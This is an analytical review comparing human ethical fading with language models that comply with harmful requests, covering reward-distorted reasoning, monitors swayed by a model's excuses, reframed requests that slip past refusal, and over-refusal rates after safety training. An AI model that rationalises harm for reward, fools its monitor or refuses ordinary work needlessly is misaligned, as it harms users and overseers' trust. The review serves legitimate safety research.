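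Framing affects how much one can learn by asking a model about its own wrongdoing. Li and colleagues' agents committed 298 violations that a panel of other models classed as intentional. When the researchers asked each agent's model to judge the run in a separate session, the models called 247 of these violations (83 per cent) unethical. Li and colleagues describe this as a gap between recognising a violation and acting on it. But the models were told to look for misconduct only when judging the runs, not when doing the task. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point that a later answer doesn't establish what a model believed when it gave an earlier one.

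The same problem arose with the buyer who had signed for the dangerous factory, but she was likely to err in the opposite direction because she had a decision to defend. A model in a new session has no decision to defend and has a reason to look for harm, so it may recognise more harm than it did while working.

### Whether reward can supply a motive

Self-deception, unlike inattention, needs a motive to look away. On Tenbrunsel and Messick's account, a person deceives himself because he gains from doing wrong and would be troubled by seeing it clearly. He would have no temptation without the gain, and if seeing the wrong didn't trouble him, he could do it knowingly.

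Disregarding harm could benefit models in training because developers reward them for completing tasks. Suppose that a model sometimes notices a harm, stops and scores 0, and sometimes disregards the harm, finishes and scores 1. Training strengthens whatever processing led to the 1. If that was a weak response to the harm, or a convenient argument that the harm didn't count, the model will do more of the same. This can happen without the model feeling any guilt. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) cites a theory of human self-deception that doesn't depend on guilt either. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that self-deception evolved to help people conceal their lies, since people who believe their own story give fewer signs of lying.

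Howe and Carroll's experiment is the best evidence that reward can distort a model's reasoning. They rewarded copies of a model for opposite preferences, such as taking money now or waiting for more, and then gave each copy written principles that required the reverse of what it had learned. As training progressed, the copies disregarded the principles more often, and their reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to fit the rewarded choice. This happened whichever preference was rewarded, so the arguments seem to have followed the reward and not the merits of either choice.

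In most of these tests, though, the model had to say which answer it thought was right before going through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. Without this requirement, the effect usually remained but was less consistent.

The best argument against treating reward as a motive is that reward operates only during training. A negotiator who lies for $100 wants the money while she is lying, but a model in use gets nothing for finishing a task. It has only the habits it formed in training, and a strong habit of finishing tasks can explain harmful compliance without assuming that the model avoids noticing the harm. As far as anyone knows, the model loses nothing by noticing it either. The Gemma models that put an ethical disclaimer before harmful content did not need to avoid the subject of ethics to produce that content.

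Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether motives given in a prompt affect models as they affect people. They repeated, on ten models, four political experiments in which cues about party loyalty had moved people's opinions towards their party. The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. But a model that hasn't been assigned a party has no party loyalty to protect, and several models gave too few answers to analyse. So the result shows that mentioning a motive in a prompt doesn't create one, but leaves open whether training could.

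*Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that people gain from self-deception because sincerity persuades an audience that is watching for lies. A model would have a similar incentive if its training rewarded it for convincing whoever reads its reasoning. In Howe and Carroll's tests, a small monitoring model sometimes caught a violation when it saw only the answer, then approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. But that monitor had no part in the training, so the excuses in the reasoning can't have developed to fool it.

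A model's reward can plausibly stand in for what a person gains by acting wrongly. A model's reason to avoid seeing the moral problem is harder to identify, though a learned rule may come close to providing one. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, models that had learned a written constitution were far more likely than the original model to argue around their rules. An excuse is useful only to a model that has learned a rule to get around, and Tenbrunsel and Messick's theory implies something similar about people with high standards. But those models had noticed the problem, so they were excusing their behavior rather than failing to see it. The original model came closer to overlooking the problem, but it also had less to overlook because it had not learned the constitution.

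### Whether people have a gap in training too

The comparison also works in reverse, since people may suffer from mismatched generalization too. A child learns not to steal when a parent makes her give back another child's toy. Thirty years later she moves a cost from one column of a spreadsheet to another, and a pension fund loses money. She can't see anyone who has lost anything, and nobody has used the word "steal", so her rule against stealing may never come to mind. Similarly, a model that learned to refuse harmful requests phrased as blunt questions may not refuse them when they are phrased as a specification. If this is right, much of what looks like ethical fading can happen without a motive or a frame that hides anything.

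Shaw and colleagues suggest that models' moral judgments shift under pressure partly because their training texts contain relatively few examples of people behaving well in adverse conditions. Office workers may have the same shortage, since trainees seldom hear about an accountant who quietly refuses to backdate a sale. In line with this, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes a study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi in which computer science students had met various ethical theories, but few referred to them when making decisions. Tenbrunsel and Messick also expected ethics courses to achieve little, but because the courses ignore self-deception. Disappointing results from ethics courses therefore don't favour either explanation.

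If people's moral habits respond to what wrongs usually look like, people should also make the opposite mistake and condemn harmless acts that resemble familiar wrongs. Participants in the studies on distance condemned a woman who cut up an old flag for cleaning rags, though nobody was hurt. This could be the human version of over-refusal, or it could be a considered belief that a flag deserves respect, in which case it isn't a mistake.

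A training experiment would be more informative. Trainee buyers could practise finding dangers in factory files, with one group using photographs and witness statements, another using spreadsheets and a third using both. Later, all of them would judge a file in a format that nobody had practised, such as an insurance schedule, and half would earn a bonus for choosing a cheap supplier. If people miss dangers because they lack training, mixed practice should help most with the new format and the bonus should matter little. If they miss dangers because they avoid noticing them, the bonus should undo much of the benefit of practice.

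Existing results count against the idea that an unfamiliar setting alone explains ethical fading. People in the die-rolling experiment lied more when they had an excuse, and Ehrich and Irwin's shoppers asked too little about things they cared about. Unfamiliarity explains neither result, though it may still explain many cases in which the person had little to gain.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that any finite agent must trade breadth (how many beings it considers) against depth (how thoroughly it works out what will happen to them). Their formal framework covers both people and machines without relying on motive or training. It implies that the bus company's analyst, absorbed in calculating maintenance costs, would have less capacity left to consider the passengers. However, the larger Gemma models gave more unsafe answers than the smallest, which is the opposite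 of what we would expect if capacity were the main problem.

### Predictions on which the explanations differ

In the table, "fading" refers to the original account based on self-deception. "A gap in training" refers to mismatched generalization in models or its proposed counterpart in people.

| Question | Fading | Noticing and excusing | Gap in training | Known about models | Known about people |
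|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm represented at the moment of compliance? | Weakly or not at all | Yes | Either | Often yes, in small open models | Disputed |
| Do more varied training examples fix the problem? | Little | Little | Yes | Partly | Not tested directly |
| Does asking about the harm first fix it? | Mostly | Little | Only if this makes the request look familiar | It helps some small models | Mixed |
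| Do errors run in both directions? | No, people only miss harms | No, errors are convenient ones | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Do incentives matter? | Yes | Yes | No | In some models | Often |

The row on representation is the hardest to settle, because the gap in training is compatible with either answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that OLMo-3 formed its representation of moral content while learning to predict text, before any safety training. Refusal came later and was largely separate from that representation. When the researcher swapped parts of the model's internal state between matched requests, refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the wider moral content behind the model's judgments. Such a model could judge a request wrong when asked and still not refuse it, because the wrong barely registered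 as harm. This favours a gap in training. But the causal test used 42 pairs of requests in one model, and less direct tests on Llama 3.1 suggested that its refusals draw on broader moral content.

*HARC* complicates the phrase "at the moment of compliance", because some models that had failed to register the harm in a request did register it in their own reply while writing it. Whether a model registers the harm can therefore change within a few words. The researchers then trained two models to connect the harm signal with refusal, both when reading a request and when replying. Afterwards, disguised requests succeeded a little over a fifth as often, and needless refusals did not increase. This supports the view that the models had the signal but lacked the connection, though the training also included ordinary examples of refusal.

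*Principled Under Pressure* has the best evidence on incentives, because it pairs each scenario with a version without the pressure. In scenarios where OLMo-3 took the wrong option at least some of the time, it acted against its own judgment in 19 per cent of cases with the incentive and 10 per cent without it. The difference is only just distinguishable from chance, but the probabilities the model gave to each option showed a smaller effect more clearly. Llama 3.1 also acted against its judgment under pressure. Qwen 2.5, gpt-oss-20b and Tulu 3 showed no detectable effect.

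Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model and Tulu 3 started as the same network and differ only in their later training, which therefore seems to determine whether incentives matter. A gap in training alone does not give a reason to expect incentives to have an effect. Rewards during training could explain the effect, but one would have to identify what Meta rewarded that the makers of Tulu 3 did not.

Benchmarks without such paired versions are less useful here. Rule-breaking in Li and colleagues' scenarios ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, but every version included a target, so we can't tell how much the target contributed. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that models made the moral choice between 7.9 and 76.3 per cent of the time when acting well could leave them worse off. That range reflects differences between models more than the effect of temptation.

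When OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 reasoned about what was at stake before acting, both moved back towards their own judgments, as fading predicts. But the reasoning seems to have drawn the models towards the written rule more than towards the people affected. In scenarios where obeying an approval rule would harm someone absent, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and gpt-oss-20b towards obeying it, while in Llama 3.1 the effect shrank to about a seventh of its usual size.

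## Whether pointing out the moral side brings it back

Suppose a clothing chain clips a card to every factory file with the question "Could anyone get hurt?" If a buyer was about to choose a factory with locked fire exits because she hadn't thought about the workers, the card should sometimes change her mind. If she had thought about them and told herself that every factory in the district does the same, she learns nothing from the card and will probably choose the factory anyway.

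A reminder is therefore an appealing test of ethical fading in models as well as people. If an engineering description keeps a model from detecting the harm in a request, telling the model to consider harm should make it refuse more often. The instruction should make little difference if the model detected the harm and helped anyway.

Early results with people were encouraging. Trang (2011) describes a study from Northwestern University's Kellogg School in which the odds of telling the truth in a moral dilemma were 4.5 times higher if people thought or talked about the choice first. If half of those who decide at once tell the truth, about 82 per cent of those who think or talk first would do so. Recent experiments with far more people have found no comparable effect, though they tested prepared questions instead of open-ended thought.

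### The questions companies give their staff

Large companies often give employees "contemplation questions" to ask themselves before a difficult decision. Wagner, Baader and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Ethics in Action*, found them at 59 per cent or more of the S&P 200 and at least 35 per cent of the Fortune Global 200. They collected 727 questions and sorted them by whether they appeal to law and reputation, company policies and culture, universal principles, the employee's own values, or the opinion of peers. Companies favour questions about law and company policy, but employees in the researchers' survey rated questions about universal principles and personal values as more useful.

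The companies' preference could matter for fading. One typical question, "Will the reputation of our company be damaged if my decision is made public?", is about business. The buyer could honestly answer no, reasoning that no journalist will ever visit the factory, and never think about the people inside.

Baader and colleagues tested whether such questions work in two experiments where participants made decisions in written scenarios with money at stake. In the first, 1,986 people either saw a question or didn't. Seeing one made no difference to how ethically they decided, whether it referred to themselves, their peers or the company. *Promoting Integrity through Simple but Smart Questions*, an earlier conference summary by team member Witt, reported that a few of the 15 questions helped. But even if none of them worked, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would pass the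 usual statistical test, so the later result is safer to rely on.

People can skim a question without thinking about it, so this result doesn't show that the participants had already noticed the moral side. The second experiment therefore required its 1,322 participants to answer the questions. According to Witt, participants were meant to decide once without any questions and again two weeks later, after answering some. Answering had no overall effect either.

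However, the effect depended on moral identity, meaning how central being moral is to a person's self-image. Answering questions led to marginally more ethical decisions among people with a strong moral identity and significantly fewer among those with a weak one.

Fading predicts the first half of this, since a reminder can only bring back values that a person has. But "marginally" means that the evidence fell short of the usual standard. Fading doesn't predict the second half, because if people with a weak moral identity have little to bring back, answering a question should have no effect on them. Baader and colleagues explain the second half by motivated moral reasoning, in which people argue towards the conclusion they want. Someone who has to write down whether the public would approve may use the answer to make an excuse. Participants may also have resented being lectured. And a difference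 between groups is less likely than most results to replicate when the overall effect is zero, particularly if the researchers hadn't planned to look for it.

### Asking people what is right

In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) used a stronger prompt and found a larger effect. In a laboratory in Bonn, 320 people made 36 choices about how much they and a stranger would receive. The selfish option always gave the chooser 10 more tokens. The other option sometimes helped the stranger and sometimes hurt them. For example, someone with 110 tokens facing a stranger with 120 could give up 10 to raise the stranger to 204. Someone with 90 facing a stranger with 180 could give up 10 to cut the stranger to 96, which makes the two nearly equal but destroys 94 tokens in total.

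Kurschilgen asked some participants which option in each pair was morally right, before they knew whether they would be choosing or receiving. Their answers stayed on the screen when they later chose for real. They gave up an average of 71 tokens out of a possible 180, compared with 37 among participants he hadn't asked (p = 0.005).

They also disagreed more, with the spread of choices rising by a third (p = 0.002) in rounds where efficiency and equality conflict. Men moved towards maximising the total, and women towards equality or helping whoever had less.

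Kurschilgen's model explains why both happened. Each choice is a weighted average of what pays most, what the group does, and what the person thinks is right:

choice = (*m* × money + *n* × norm + *r* × right) / (*m* + *n* + *r*)

Moral reflection raises *r*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the selfish choice is 0, one person's ideal is 80 and another's is −80. If *m* is 3, *r* is 1 and the group has no influence, they choose 20 and −20. If *r* rises to 2, they choose 32 and −32. Both choices are less selfish, but they are further apart. A company that reminds its staff to do what is right can expect something similar when staff disagree about what is right.

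In this model, complete fading would mean that *r* was zero. It wasn't, because people who had not been prompted still gave up 37 tokens. Some of their concern may have faded, but the prompt also did more than point out a moral question. With their own answers in front of them, participants could be selfish only by contradicting themselves. Kurschilgen describes this as reducing "moral wiggle room", the scope for acting selfishly while still thinking well of oneself. That is closer to taking away an excuse than to making people notice a moral question they had missed.

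Participants' opinions also give a rough idea of how much selfishness a reminder can't remove. Averaged over all the sessions, unprompted people gave up about 35 tokens and prompted people about 65, while the prompted people's own opinions called for about 102. The prompt therefore closed a little under half of the gap. Fading can't explain the rest, because it remained while people were looking at their own moral opinions. Either they had decided that the money mattered more, or they had found it easy to state a high standard before they knew they would have to meet it.

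Being more generous after the prompt also cost each person only about four cents on average, because the computer paid out just four of the 36 choices, at a euro per 100 tokens. The buyer who rejects the cheaper factory, by contrast, may have to explain a missed budget.

Some participants also saw that earlier ones had mostly chosen the selfish option. This didn't make them reliably more selfish, and the moral question worked about as well on them as on the others. So the question probably didn't work by changing what participants thought other people do, although it may have suggested what the experimenter hoped they would do.

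### Ethical instructions in a prompt

Developers can put an ethical reminder in front of every conversation a model has. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, compared different wordings of such a reminder in more than 600 simulated group conversations. In each, ten agents running on the same model talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents could speak to the group, whisper to each other, or write a private monologue. Some had no ethical instruction, while others had four short rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as thoughtful people who should trust their own judgment.

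Fukui's main measure was "dissociation", a gap between an agent's private ethical thinking and its public conduct. In Llama 3.3's Japanese conversations, the short rules increased dissociation and adding reasons reduced it. Llama in English, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't show the same pattern, and none of the 21 comparisons outside Llama's Japanese conversations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The Japanese result isn't really a confirmation either, because Fukui took those conversations from his earlier study, which had suggested the hypotheses.

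The dissociation measure is also a poor guide to whether an instruction helped. It rises when agents write more in private, but also when they say more to protect each other and produce less sexual content, so an instruction that only made the agents behave better would count as increasing dissociation. Every agent, including those given no ethical instructions, had also already received a long alignment text. Huynh and colleagues' cheating experiment had the same weakness, since everyone knew about the hungry children before the reminder.

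In a side result, GPT-4o mini repeated the wording of its ethical instructions more faithfully than almost any other model, yet it used the fewest phrases that suggest weighing a decision, such as "from her perspective" or "another option". Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, there was no detectable link between repeating the instruction and using such phrases. Fukui, a psychiatrist who has treated sex offenders for two decades, compares this to patients who recite the vocabulary of a treatment programme while their behaviour stays the same. His count of key phrases is crude, as he says, and a model could weigh a decision without using any of them. Still, ethical words in a reply are weak evidence that a reminder made the model notice the moral side of a task.

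Telling a model to think first doesn't reliably help. Kim and Flanigan found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning made models follow nudges towards an answer more often, whether helpful or misleading. In exploratory runs with two models, Bugaud found signs that the gap between naming a harm and helping with it persisted despite standing instructions meant as a warning.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tested whether it matters what a model is told to think about. They told three models to reason before answering, using either a long set of written safety rules or a few simple rules with example cases. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests that were worded persuasively and described falsely.

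| Model | No instruction | Long written rules | Simple rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.4% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | 48.7% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

The long rules helped Deepthought-8B, which reasons before it answers by default, but made both Llama models worse. They more than tripled the smaller Llama model's rate of harmful answers. They also made all three models refuse more harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of dangers draws a model's attention to the listed dangers and away from others, and that it makes the model react to words like "eliminate" even in a harmless question about eliminating jobs.

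Two other explanations for the Llama results seem at least as likely. First, a page of rules and instructions makes a request look quite unlike the ones in a model's safety training, so a model that had learned to refuse a familiar kind of message may no longer recognise it. This would be mismatched generalization caused by the reminder itself. Second, an instruction to deliberate may lead a model that would have refused at once to reason its way into complying. Answering questions seems to have had a similar effect on people with a weak moral identity.

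Better-designed deliberation can help. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) had models consider rules about how to behave, then rules about safety, and then revise the whole answer. Using all three steps worked best, and each step alone brought only small improvements.

### Training models to reason about safety rules

Training could make a model consider the moral side without an instruction in every request. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for the company's first reasoning models, the o-series. The method teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The researchers reported that it made models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar kinds of input.

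*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how researchers now apply the method to smaller models. They give a strong reasoning model a request and the relevant rules, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. They then train the smaller model to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to learn to recall the rules without being shown them. This would be close to an ideal remedy for a model that overlooks harm when a request looks like bookkeeping.

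The results are weaker in small open models. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B on 500 examples of reasoning over detailed rules. Compliance with the falsely described requests fell from 19.4 to 15.0 per cent in Llama and from 48.7 to 39.7 per cent in Deepthought. Training on the same requests with simple rules and cases reduced it more, to 12.2 per cent in Llama and 31.1 per cent in Deepthought.

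But for these requests, the most effective of the three kinds of training involved no reasoning. When Jin and colleagues trained the models to answer every harmful request with the same sentence of refusal, compliance fell to 9.0 per cent in Llama and 6.1 in Deepthought. A model can evidently become much safer without writing about harm. However, this training also makes it refuse many more harmless requests, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that training on short stock refusals can substantially damage a model's ability to reason.

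Jin and colleagues then replaced the fixed examples with rewards. The model lost a point for complying with a harmful request and gained one for refusing with some reasoning, and a further penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Compliance with the falsely described requests fell to 8.1 per cent in Llama and 23.0 in Deepthought. The share of harmless questions answered rose slightly, from 88.0 to 89.1 per cent in Llama and from 88.8 to 91.2 in Deepthought. So safety and helpfulness can improve together, though Llama's gain amounts to only about three of the 250 harmless questions. The reward also required only that a refusal include some reasoning, not that the reasoning be good, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the models seeing the harm more clearly.

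Other versions of this training have sharply increased needless refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after two kinds of safety training, one of which teaches reasoning over policies. Needless refusals rose from 1.6 per cent to 36.4 per cent with that method and to 41.2 per cent with the other. Both trained versions refused every harmful aim that the text stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the aim from scattered pieces. A reframed request poses a similar problem, because the model has to infer the harm.

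*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a model trained to reason over policies refused a harmless question because it contained the word "weed", while a model trained simply to assess whether the request was harmful answered it. This single example was chosen to show the second method's advantage, but it illustrates how a model can apply a rule to the wording as easily as to the harm. Methods without such reasoning can also cause over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports an over-refusal rate of 31.6 per cent for one that trains on preferred answers, and found that the reasoning methods' main drawback was the extra computation they need for each reply.

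Timing may be part of the problem. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the internal signal for refusal in several reasoning models as they worked. It lasted through the early reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the reply. If that is typical, a reminder at the start of a conversation would reinforce a signal the model already has and later loses. But Zhao and colleagues found that the signal for refusal is distinct from the signal for harm, so the drop doesn't show that the models stopped representing the harm.

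### What a successful reminder would prove

Even a reminder that worked perfectly wouldn't establish that anything had faded, as the earlier example of a refusal score shows. Two versions of the household assistant that the father asks to sort the week's spending refuse at similar rates for different reasons. Bookkeeping language had weakened the harm signal in the well-trained version, which refuses 23 per cent of the time. The original version has the full signal but gives it little weight, and refuses 27 per cent of the time.

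Adding the instruction "Consider whether this gives away a secret" restores the signal to full strength in the well-trained assistant. In the original assistant, it raises the weight on harm enough to match, so both now refuse 88 per cent of the time. The signal had weakened only in the well-trained assistant, but nobody could tell the two apart from their replies.

The instruction might also have made the assistant warier of everything, but then it would refuse more harmless requests too. To find out whether the reminder restores the harm signal inside the model or makes the model give an existing signal more weight, a researcher would have to measure the signal with and without the reminder. Nobody appears to have done this for requests that differ only in their description.

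With people, a reminder can succeed by removing an excuse or by showing them which rule the experimenter or boss expects them to follow. Failure is also ambiguous, because the buyer might not have read the card, or, if her fading is motivated, she might have read it and found a reason to ignore the moral side again.

Still, the results fit some explanations better than others. They fit simple inattention worst, because a question should correct it most easily, yet people who had to answer questions did no better overall. Motivated fading remains possible, partly because it is compatible with almost any outcome. The view that people notice the moral side and excuse themselves explains the most, including the worse decisions of people with a weak moral identity and the selfishness that persisted despite people's own moral opinions. In models, the same instruction had varied effects and often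 increased needless refusals. Differences in training explain this more easily than the idea that models overlook a harm that any reminder would reveal.

A better test would separate reminders about the victims from reminders about the rule. One card in the buyer's file could state that 40 people work behind the locked doors, without mentioning what she ought to do. Another could state that company policy forbids suppliers with locked exits, without mentioning the people. If she had stopped thinking about the workers, the first card should be enough to bring the moral side back.
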